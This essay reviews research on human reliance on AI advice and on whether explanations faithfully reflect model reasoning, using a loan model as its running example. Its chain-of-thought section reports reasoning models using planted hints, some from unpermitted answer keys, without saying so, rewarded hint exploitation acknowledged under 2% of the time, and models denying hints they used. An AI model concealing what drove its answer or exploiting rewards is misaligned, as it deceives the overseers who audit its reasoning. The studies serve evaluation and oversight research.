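Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* bases the decision to hand over control on whether the model's mistakes overlap with people's. Nothing is lost by handing over control if the model errs only where people also err, but it may always be worth keeping a person in charge if the model errs on cases that people get right.

Suppose an officer and the loan model judge the same 100 applications. The officer makes 15 mistakes and the model makes 10. If the officer's mistakes include all ten of the model's, the two disagree about five applications, and the model is right about all five. If they never make a mistake on the same application, they disagree about 25, and the model is right about 15 of them. The table gives the number of correct final decisions under three ways of settling the disagreements.

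| | Always follow the model | Toss a coin | Always pick the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer shares all ten of the model's mistakes | 90 | 87.5 | 90 |
| Officer and model share no mistakes | 90 | 87.5 | 100 |

With perfect supervision, the score is 100 minus the number of shared mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, we would expect 1.5 shared ones (10% of 15), so the limit would be 98.5. But an officer who cannot tell when the model is wrong does equally badly in both rows. Even with no shared mistakes, the officer has to pick the right side in more than 15 of the 25 disagreements to beat the model alone.

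In practice, people and models do make different mistakes. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a model was more accurate than physicians on the easier chest X-rays, and physicians were more accurate on the difficult ones. A strategy in which the model read each X-ray first and passed it to a physician when uncertain outperformed both. Physicians using this strategy don't have to judge the model's advice on every case, but it depends on the model being uncertain about the cases that physicians read more accurately.

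### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong cases

The usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictory conclusions. If people with a model do worse than the model alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet when researchers look at the mistakes, they often find that people accepted wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much. The definition also leaves out what people could have known when they decided. A loan officer who approves an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying has not judged badly if that applicant defaults.

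Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as the probability that someone goes with the model, given that the two disagree. Their baseline is the score of the person or the model alone, whichever is better. Their benchmark is the best expected score anyone could get by choosing between the two answers case by case. They then calculate the best score possible for someone who follows the model exactly as often as the real participant did. This splits the participant's shortfall into two parts:

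reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at that reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at that reliance level − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

If the files contain enough information to show who is right, the benchmark for the officer and model who share no mistakes is 100 and the baseline is 90. An officer who follows the model in all 25 disagreements scores 90. That is the highest score possible for someone who always follows the model, so the reliance loss is (100 − 90)/10 = 1 and the discrimination loss is 0.

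A second officer follows the model in 15 disagreements, which is the ideal number, but the model is right in only nine of them. This officer scores 88 (75 undisputed cases, nine correct switches and four correct refusals to switch). The reliance loss is 0 and the discrimination loss is (100 − 88)/10 = 1.2. The officer's problem is failing to pick out the right cases, which advice to trust the model more, or less, would not address.

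The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with texts. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper limit that assumes people could have known the recorded outcomes in advance, which exaggerates how well they could have done. They checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

### Agreement measured in bits

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, propose a single number for trust. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one set of answers reduces uncertainty about another. They divide this by the average time people take to answer, giving a rate in bits per second, and define the trust coefficient as

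T = (rate between people's answers and the model's) / (rate between people's answers and the truth)

A coefficient above 1 means that people's answers match the model's more closely than they match the truth, which Schmidt and Biessmann interpret as too much trust. The average time people take to decide cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, although they say the coefficient also reflects it.

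In their experiment, people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. T was 0.713 with no highlighted words, 0.961 with words chosen by LIME, and 1.215 with words chosen by a simpler method. The simpler method led to the most "excessive" trust but also to the most accurate and fastest work. It raised people's accuracy from 78.0% to 84.5% and cut their average time from 8.9 to 6.7 seconds.

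The participants never saw the model's predictions and did not know there was a model, so trust in the ordinary sense cannot explain why their answers resembled the model's. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) similarly criticizes the coefficient for measuring agreement rather than reliance. The paper suggests showing people a task without the model's answer and asking whether they would rather leave it to the model or do it themselves. For the loan officer, that choice would be quite close to handing over control.

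### Explanations that make all advice more persuasive

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the model in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the model, while the model alone spotted them 87% of the time. Anything that made people follow the model's advice more often would have raised their scores.

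They therefore recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for tasks on which people and the model were about equally good: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants saw its advice before answering, and the researchers compared separate groups instead of each person's first and second answers. One group saw the advice with the model's confidence, and others also saw explanations. For the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus only if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not reach by copying the model.

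On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the model's advice and confidence, they reached 89%, better than the model alone. When an explanation of the model's answer was added, they reached 88%. On the other tasks too, people gained from the advice but not significantly from any explanation, even one written by a human expert. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

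Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of these mistakes obvious and learned to rely on the model less.

Bansal and colleagues thought that explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the logic questions and found that people followed the model slightly too often but lost very little by doing so. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so explanations that only made people more sceptical would have helped them little.

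*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off using the measures that Schemmer and colleagues defined. Explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than feature-based explanations did. But people who saw examples were less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

Explanations have not helped doctors much more than they have helped crowdworkers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map of what had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

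A 2023 trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. In the trial, 457 American clinicians read short descriptions of patients and judged what was causing each patient's breathing failure. Without a model, they were right 73% of the time. A sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when its advice came with explanations in the form of heat maps on the chest X-rays. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference could easily have been chance, and even if it was real, the heat maps prevented only about a fifth of the loss in accuracy.

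### Do people and models do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

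Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with it on pictures of birds. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. This is rather awkward for supervision, since a bank has most reason to buy a model when it is better than the bank's officers, which is when the officers are least likely to improve on it.

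In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier review to cover experiments with generative AI. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As before, people working with AI did better overall than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

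The new result fits the older experiments better than it may seem to. People gain most from AI that is better than they are, and explanations that make them follow such an AI more often will raise their scores even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. The comparison is also exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways, such as the task or the participants.

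In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work. This gives some support for dividing cases between them, as the X-ray strategy did, instead of having people review every case.

### Thinking first and checking cheaply

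Explanations may fail because people do not read them carefully. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each explanation. Instead, people form a general impression of whether the AI is competent, and the mere presence of explanations can improve that impression. The researchers tested cognitive forcing functions, which are ways to make people think.

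The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some had no AI. Others immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. The remaining groups had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first.

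These obstacles significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing everything at once, but did not eliminate it. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than people who do not. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A bank that chose its software by asking officers which version they trusted could easily choose the one that leads to the most mistakes.

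Kraft and colleagues found something similar among professional sleep scorers. When the scorers finished their own scoring before using the model as a check, explanations improved their detection of individual events by about 30% over black-box help. Most still preferred to have help from the start, which was faster.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) think that people who accept advice without checking it may be making a sensible choice. Checking takes effort, and people do it when the effort is small compared with the benefit. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, verifying an explanation of a reading question requires reading the passage.

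Five studies tested over-reliance on a model's advice using mazes, where following a proposed route is much quicker than finding one. In the first, with 340 people, explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard but not when they were easy. The next two found a larger reduction when the explanations were easier to understand. In the fourth, people relied less on wrong advice when correct answers earned them more money. In the fifth, people valued explanations more when the mazes were harder or the explanations were simpler.

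The result about money is relevant to all of these experiments. Trust, as defined earlier, requires something to be at stake, but Schemmer and colleagues paid only 12 cents for each correct answer. Loan officers who could lose their jobs might check a model's advice more carefully than crowdworkers do. But they might also have forty files to get through, which would leave less time to check each one.

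### Fluent explanations and sources

Language models can write a plausible justification for almost any answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations without checking that they are accurate or consistent. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to counteract under-reliance without encouraging people who already trust the system too much.

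*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as in the older studies. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, since sources and contradictions both give people something to check.

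*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that a measure of appropriate reliance can improve without a detectable improvement in how well people tell right advice from wrong. Written explanations raised the measure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on people's willingness to follow advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

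A bank could get the same result by making its officers slightly more likely to follow advice in general. Suppose the loan model's advice is right 80% of the time, and explanations make officers 5 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. Appropriate reliance rises by 4 points from the good advice (80% of 5) and falls by 1 point from the bad, a net gain of 3 points, even though the officers are no better at recognising bad advice.

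In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied on the AI followed it more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. They also used its explanations slightly more (a correlation of 0.26).

### When an explanation helps

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people only when they let them verify the model's answer, which fits most of these results. A route through a maze does this, and so does a source that the reader can open. A heat map on an X-ray may show which areas influenced the model's answer, but a doctor still has to make the diagnosis to know whether that answer was right. Highlighted words in a hotel review likewise don't prove that the review is fake.

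The account also explains why forcing people to think can work even when the model's explanation is no better, since someone who has already made their own decision can compare the advice with it. It also fits the book reviews that were an exception, because people could see for themselves that the model was wrong.

Loan decisions are a difficult case because nobody can check today whether an applicant will default within two years. An explanation therefore cannot let the officer verify the score, but it can let the officer check the data used to calculate it. If an explanation gives low income as the main reason for a refusal, the officer can compare the recorded income with the payslip and catch a typing error. Such an explanation would help with faulty data but not with a model that has learned the wrong pattern.

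### What reliance can show

These experiments measure whether people follow a model's advice, which they may do for reasons other than trust. A bank officer may follow the model because they are short of time, because overruling it means filling in a form, or because the bank forbids overruling it. Even in an experiment, someone may follow advice they doubt because they doubt their own answer more. Before treating following advice as evidence of readiness to act on it, a researcher needs to know that people could easily have refused the advice and had time to consider it.

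Following good advice also does not show that a person could tell it was good, because an officer who accepts every recommendation will accept all the correct ones. A more useful measure is how much more often people switch to correct advice than to wrong advice. The difference was only 1.5 points for Schemmer and colleagues' participants who received no explanations. Researchers can calculate it only if some of the advice is wrong and they know which.

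Experimenters usually make the advice wrong quite often, because otherwise they would need far more participants. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the advice was wrong half the time, although the model's real error rate was 14%. In practice, a loan officer may see dozens of sound scores between bad ones and gradually stop checking them. To test whether its officers still notice errors, a bank could mix some scores it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work and correct any decisions based on them before telling the applicants.

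## Tests of whether an explanation is true of the model

Someone who trusts a model because of how it reasons needs an accurate account of that reasoning. If the loan model relies on postcodes but its explanations cite late payments, an officer who approves of penalising late payments will trust the model for something it does not do. That trust is not intrinsic in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* takes from Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful because people compare it with their own idea of a good decision. For example, three late payments sound like a sensible reason to refuse a loan even if the model ignored them. Researchers therefore have to experiment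 on the model to find out whether an explanation is faithful.

### Replacing what the model has learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested feature attribution methods for images. These methods produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the model's answer. The models were neural networks, which store what they learn in weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers keeps the network's structure but erases everything it learned, so a map that explains what the network learned should then look very different.

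The researchers took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and randomised it in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each step they compared the new maps with the originals, by eye and with several measures of similarity. They ran the same test on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and clothing.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. If a method gives the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot be explaining how images relate to labels.

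| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output | Passed |
| GradCAM | Finds which regions matter, using the gradient at a late layer | Passed |
| Guided BackProp | Works out the gradient but discards negative values along the way | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps together | Failed |
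| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Multiply gradients by the pixel values | Mixed |

Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same maps however much of the network was random. In the mixed cases, people could still make out a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the correlation with the original map, counting whether each pixel's influence was positive or negative, fell to zero almost at once. The bird remained visible because the methods in these mixed cases multiply by the image itself, so its shape appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

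Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image without using a model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. A person who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the network answered "bird" may easily assume the outline shows why it gave that answer.

A bank could run the same test on its refusal letters. If it scrambled the loan model's weights and the letters still cited late payments in the same cases, the letters could not be describing what the model had learned. Passing the test would prove much less than failing it. A method that coloured each pixel according to an arbitrary weight would change completely when the weights changed, but explain nothing. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that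 leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. It suggests that random weights may make the gradients noisier, in which case the change in the map is partly due to noise.

Failing the test is not quite conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images and the task. It used pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained networks to label only one of them. On these pictures Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed. A photograph with one main object barely tests whether a method can separate relevant from irrelevant parts. But many real photographs have one main object, and the original warning still applies to them. The two-object pictures also improved on the original test because the researchers chose which object determined the label and so knew what a correct map should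 highlight.

### Running the same explanation twice

LIME makes randomly altered copies of an application, so a second run uses different copies and may produce a different explanation. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured the effect of this randomness. They generated data with eight features and labels set by a known rule. The first few features sorted cases into six groups, and within each group a particular set of three features determined the label. They trained a complicated model on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group, and recorded the three features it ranked highest.

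Different runs of LIME picked different features. LIME also tended to pick the features that sorted cases into groups, and in several groups it picked these in place of the ones that decided the label. For one of those groups, the researchers made LIME's altered copies about ten times closer to the original case, and LIME then found the three features that decided the label.

One setting shows which factors matter across a wide range of cases, and the other shows which matter in cases very like this one. A refused applicant probably wants the second, but a letter that says "your main risk factor was the age of your accounts" does not show which setting the bank used.

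LIME was more stable when Zhang and colleagues trained a model to imitate COMPAS and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. It consistently chose the same five features for both: juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. They considered the explanations trustworthy because LIME was so consistent. But stability is only a weak reason to believe an explanation, even though instability is a good reason to doubt one. A method that blamed late payments for every loan refusal would be perfectly consistent, even when the refusal had another cause.

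### Planting a hint

Researchers call the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer a chain of thought. To test whether it is faithful, they plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. First they ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they treat the hint as the cause and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. The result is the share of switched answers for which it does:

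acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

If a hint changes 300 of 1,000 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in 210 of those 300, the acknowledgment rate is 70%, because the 700 unchanged answers are excluded.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) reported the first such results in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased the prompts, for example by suggesting an answer or by arranging worked examples so that the correct option followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the bias. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) describes the models as rationalising whichever answer they had selected.

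Companies then began to train reasoning models, which write much longer chains of thought. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Models trained to exploit hints for a reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that some reasoning models even deny seeing a hint that they have used.

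Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions, and recorded 10,276 switched answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but the two sets of figures are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible change in the model, and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The choice of judge made a large difference even within Young's data. One judge was the language model Claude Sonnet 4. The other method first searched for telltale phrases, then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

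| What the hint was | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All of these | 69.7% | 82.6% |

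The phrase search counted any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model might write that a professor favours B, write that it will work the problem out independently, and then argue for B. The search would count this as an acknowledgement, even though a reader would think the professor had made no difference.

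*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that rewording the judge's instructions changed the rates but affected all models similarly, so comparisons between models would still hold. But in Young's results, Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models by Claude's judgement and first by the other method.

People who use these models often see only the final answer. A simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they know. It may be partly due to length, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, an applicant who sees only the letter would miss any influence mentioned only in the chain of thought.

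### Leaving something out

An explanation that does not mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse the two. Any short account of a calculation with billions of steps has to omit most of them.

One study gave three small language models hinted questions, and the usual test classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. The researchers then replaced each of these explanations with three dots and asked the model to answer again. If the answer changed, the written reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one kind of hint. The researchers also found that a hint can work through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, a hint that a professor favors B might lead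 a model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments then help produce the answer B.

Next they sampled many explanations for the same question to see whether any would mention the hint. With 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor at least once on nearly 90% of questions. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with hints hidden in metadata or visual marks. A rate near 90% over 16 attempts can still reflect a low rate per explanation. A model with only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each explanation would mention it at least once on about 89% of questions (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but someone who read a single explanation would usually miss it.

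Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint does not make the rest of an explanation false. Whether the omission matters depends on the contract. If a refusal letter cites late payments but leaves out the postcode, when both counted, it still helps an applicant who wants to improve their score. But an auditor checking for racial discrimination needed to know about the postcode.

### Better models and ordinary questions

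Hint tests only work if hints change the model's answers. Mayne and colleagues warn of a "vanishing signal problem", in which improving models stop making the errors that such tests depend on. If a hint changes only five answers in 1,000, those five are too few to give a meaningful estimate of how often the model acknowledges the hint. This is one reason the researchers proposed the normalized simulatability gain instead. Anthropic had a related difficulty in 2025. Its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that the company had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning is faithful.

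On average, hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers from the models that Young tested. The most susceptible model, Qwen3.5-27B, was among the more accurate. But the models tested were not the strongest available, and the hints were blatant.

It is also unclear how far the results apply when nobody has planted anything. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for making chains of thought more faithful, which gained 35 percentage points on hinted questions but only 2 on ordinary ones. A bank whose supplier advertised a good score on hint tests would therefore know little about how truthfully the model explains ordinary refusals.

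Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. Karvonen and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its stated reason was the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the beginning of the list to the end, the model chose it only four times in 30. The stated reason was sensible and gave no sign that the order of the list mattered. Finding this out took an experiment on that particular prompt. A bank could run a similar test by reordering the fields in an application.

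### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin's answer is to use an interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation. If the bank scores applicants with a table of points, the deductions in the table produce the score. The table is also the explanation, so scrambling its numbers would automatically change the explanation.

This solves the problem of faithfulness, but people can still misunderstand a faithful explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a model that predicts who will catch flu. The weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age or a weak immune system.

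| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 800 people, 20% catch flu | 200 people, 30% catch flu |
| Younger people | 200 people, 5% catch flu | 800 people, 10% catch flu |
| Everyone | 1,000 people, 17% catch flu | 1,000 people, 14% catch flu |

A weighted sum that includes only vaccination adds 3 percentage points to each vaccinated person's risk. If it also includes age, it subtracts 7.5 points for vaccination, the average of the benefits in the two age groups. The sign changes because older people catch flu more often and are also more likely to get vaccinated, so the vaccination weight in the first model partly reflects the effect of age.

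Both weights are completely faithful, because each is exactly what its model adds or subtracts. But a doctor who read the first as a claim about vaccines would conclude that they cause flu. Similarly, a loan officer can truthfully tell an applicant that renting a home took 20 points off their score. The officer cannot infer that tenants are worse risks than homeowners with the same income, because the deduction might shrink or reverse if the table included income.

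The first flu model would also fail if a campaign persuaded most younger people to get vaccinated. It would raise its estimate of their risk while their real risk fell. Someone could foresee this only by knowing why vaccination had a positive weight, and the reason depends on facts about the population that are not in the model.

Lipton also argues that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A very deep decision tree or an enormous list of rules may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Rudin's solution works best for data such as a loan table with a few meaningful features, and nobody has made a leading language model that a person can read in this way.

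### Checking language models

To explain language models, people still rely on what the model writes and on tools that examine its internal activity. The written reasoning can omit something important even when it states no false cause. In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked the small Qwen model for an alternate-history timeline in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 attempts, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning did not mention how it would portray him. When the researchers replaced Wilson's name with a fictional one, the model wrote about a peace-seeking leader in only 3 of 30 attempts. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had apparently overridden the request, usually without any sign in the reasoning.

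Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation of a model's internal workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour. They judged that none of four common families of methods met all three standards. In their example, a neuron in a translation model is active whenever a sentence is about a doctor and the translation uses a masculine word. If every doctor in the test sentences is a man, the neuron might represent either doctors or men. Only a neuron that represents doctors would suggest that the model assumes doctors are male. To find out which it represents, researchers would need to test sentences about female doctors or about men in other jobs.

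The three activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help an observer predict a model's behaviour. Anthropic has used interpretability tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues say it is hard to know how much to rely on the results in such cases, and that Anthropic mostly presents them with caveats. A bank that used a language model to assess loans, and had to show that race made no difference, would still need to change only the applicant's race and compare the decisions.

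## Experiments on models that fail when the data change

The bank's held-out test cannot show how well its loan model will score applicants in a recession or a new city. Suppose the bank has lent in only one city, where people with steady incomes mostly live in certain postcodes. It trains two models, one that relies on income and another that relies on postcode. Both give held-out applicants nearly the same scores, so they perform about equally well on the test. In a second city, the postcode patterns from the first don't apply, and only the income model still works. Testing on another million records from the first city would not reveal this difference, because the two models would agree on almost all of them.

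Researchers have built faulty models on purpose to find out whether explanations can reveal such a difference in advance.

### Newsgroups and web pages

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using a standard collection of messages from internet discussion groups. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier used the names of people who posted often.

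They trained a second classifier of the same type after removing many of these features by hand. Then they collected 819 web pages on each subject to test how well both classifiers worked outside the original dataset.

| | Held-out posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the web pages. Anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on those pages. The cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points, so removing the known shortcuts did not make it reliable on new data.

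Crowdworkers who knew a little about religion, but were not experts in machine learning, then compared the two classifiers. They saw explanations from both for up to six posts, with at most six words highlighted in each, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. People were good at choosing the better classifier in all four versions of the experiment, which had 100 people each. They did best when an algorithm selected the posts so that the explanations covered many of the classifier's important words without repetition.

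Other crowdworkers tried to repair the original classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each produced a version, five more people edited each of those, and another five edited each of the results, which made 250 classifiers in the final round. Each chain of three people took about 11 minutes and, with well-chosen posts, removed around 200 words. The edited classifiers were much more accurate than the original on the web pages, which none of the workers had seen. This result is better evidence than a change in people's opinions, because the researchers measured accuracy on new data.

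Explanations probably did help here. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes by classifiers trained on the same messages but saw no explanations, and they did not notice the problem. But once people see "Posting" highlighted, they need no special knowledge to realise that it has nothing to do with God. A loan officer might be equally quick to question a field that records calls from the collections department, but would find it much harder to say whether the age of someone's oldest account will still predict default in a recession.

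The same team made this assumption explicit in a simulation. They added ten meaningless features to product reviews. In the familiar data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the new data it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of models whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 points on familiar data but by at least five points on new data. A simulated user looked at explanations from both models, distrusted every planted feature in them, and chose the model that depended less on those features. LIME helped this user choose correctly more often than a simpler method did. The explanations therefore contained the necessary information, but the simulated user recognised every meaningless feature, which a real person might not.

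### Wolves, huskies and snow

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of each image that had mattered most, and answered again.

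| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least seven students stopped trusting a model that did not deserve their trust, and most could now say why it would fail. This is warranted distrust, and it rightly concerns how the model will behave in other conditions.

The experiment is small, as the researchers note, and it had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations. Some students may have changed their answers because being asked again suggested that something was wrong. The shortcut was also very easy to spot, because snow fills a large part of a photograph, everyone recognizes it, and the classifier's two mistakes were clear evidence that it was relying on snow. Seventeen of the 27 students did not trust the classifier even before they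 saw an explanation.

### Planted shortcuts

An engineer checking a real model usually does not know whether it relies on a shortcut, or what the shortcut is. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer does not know that the model relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. They ask whether explanations would reveal this before the model is used at a hospital that prints no tag.

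The researchers trained neural networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knees, and naming dog breeds. In some of the training data, they added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. For example, they might paste the tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty.

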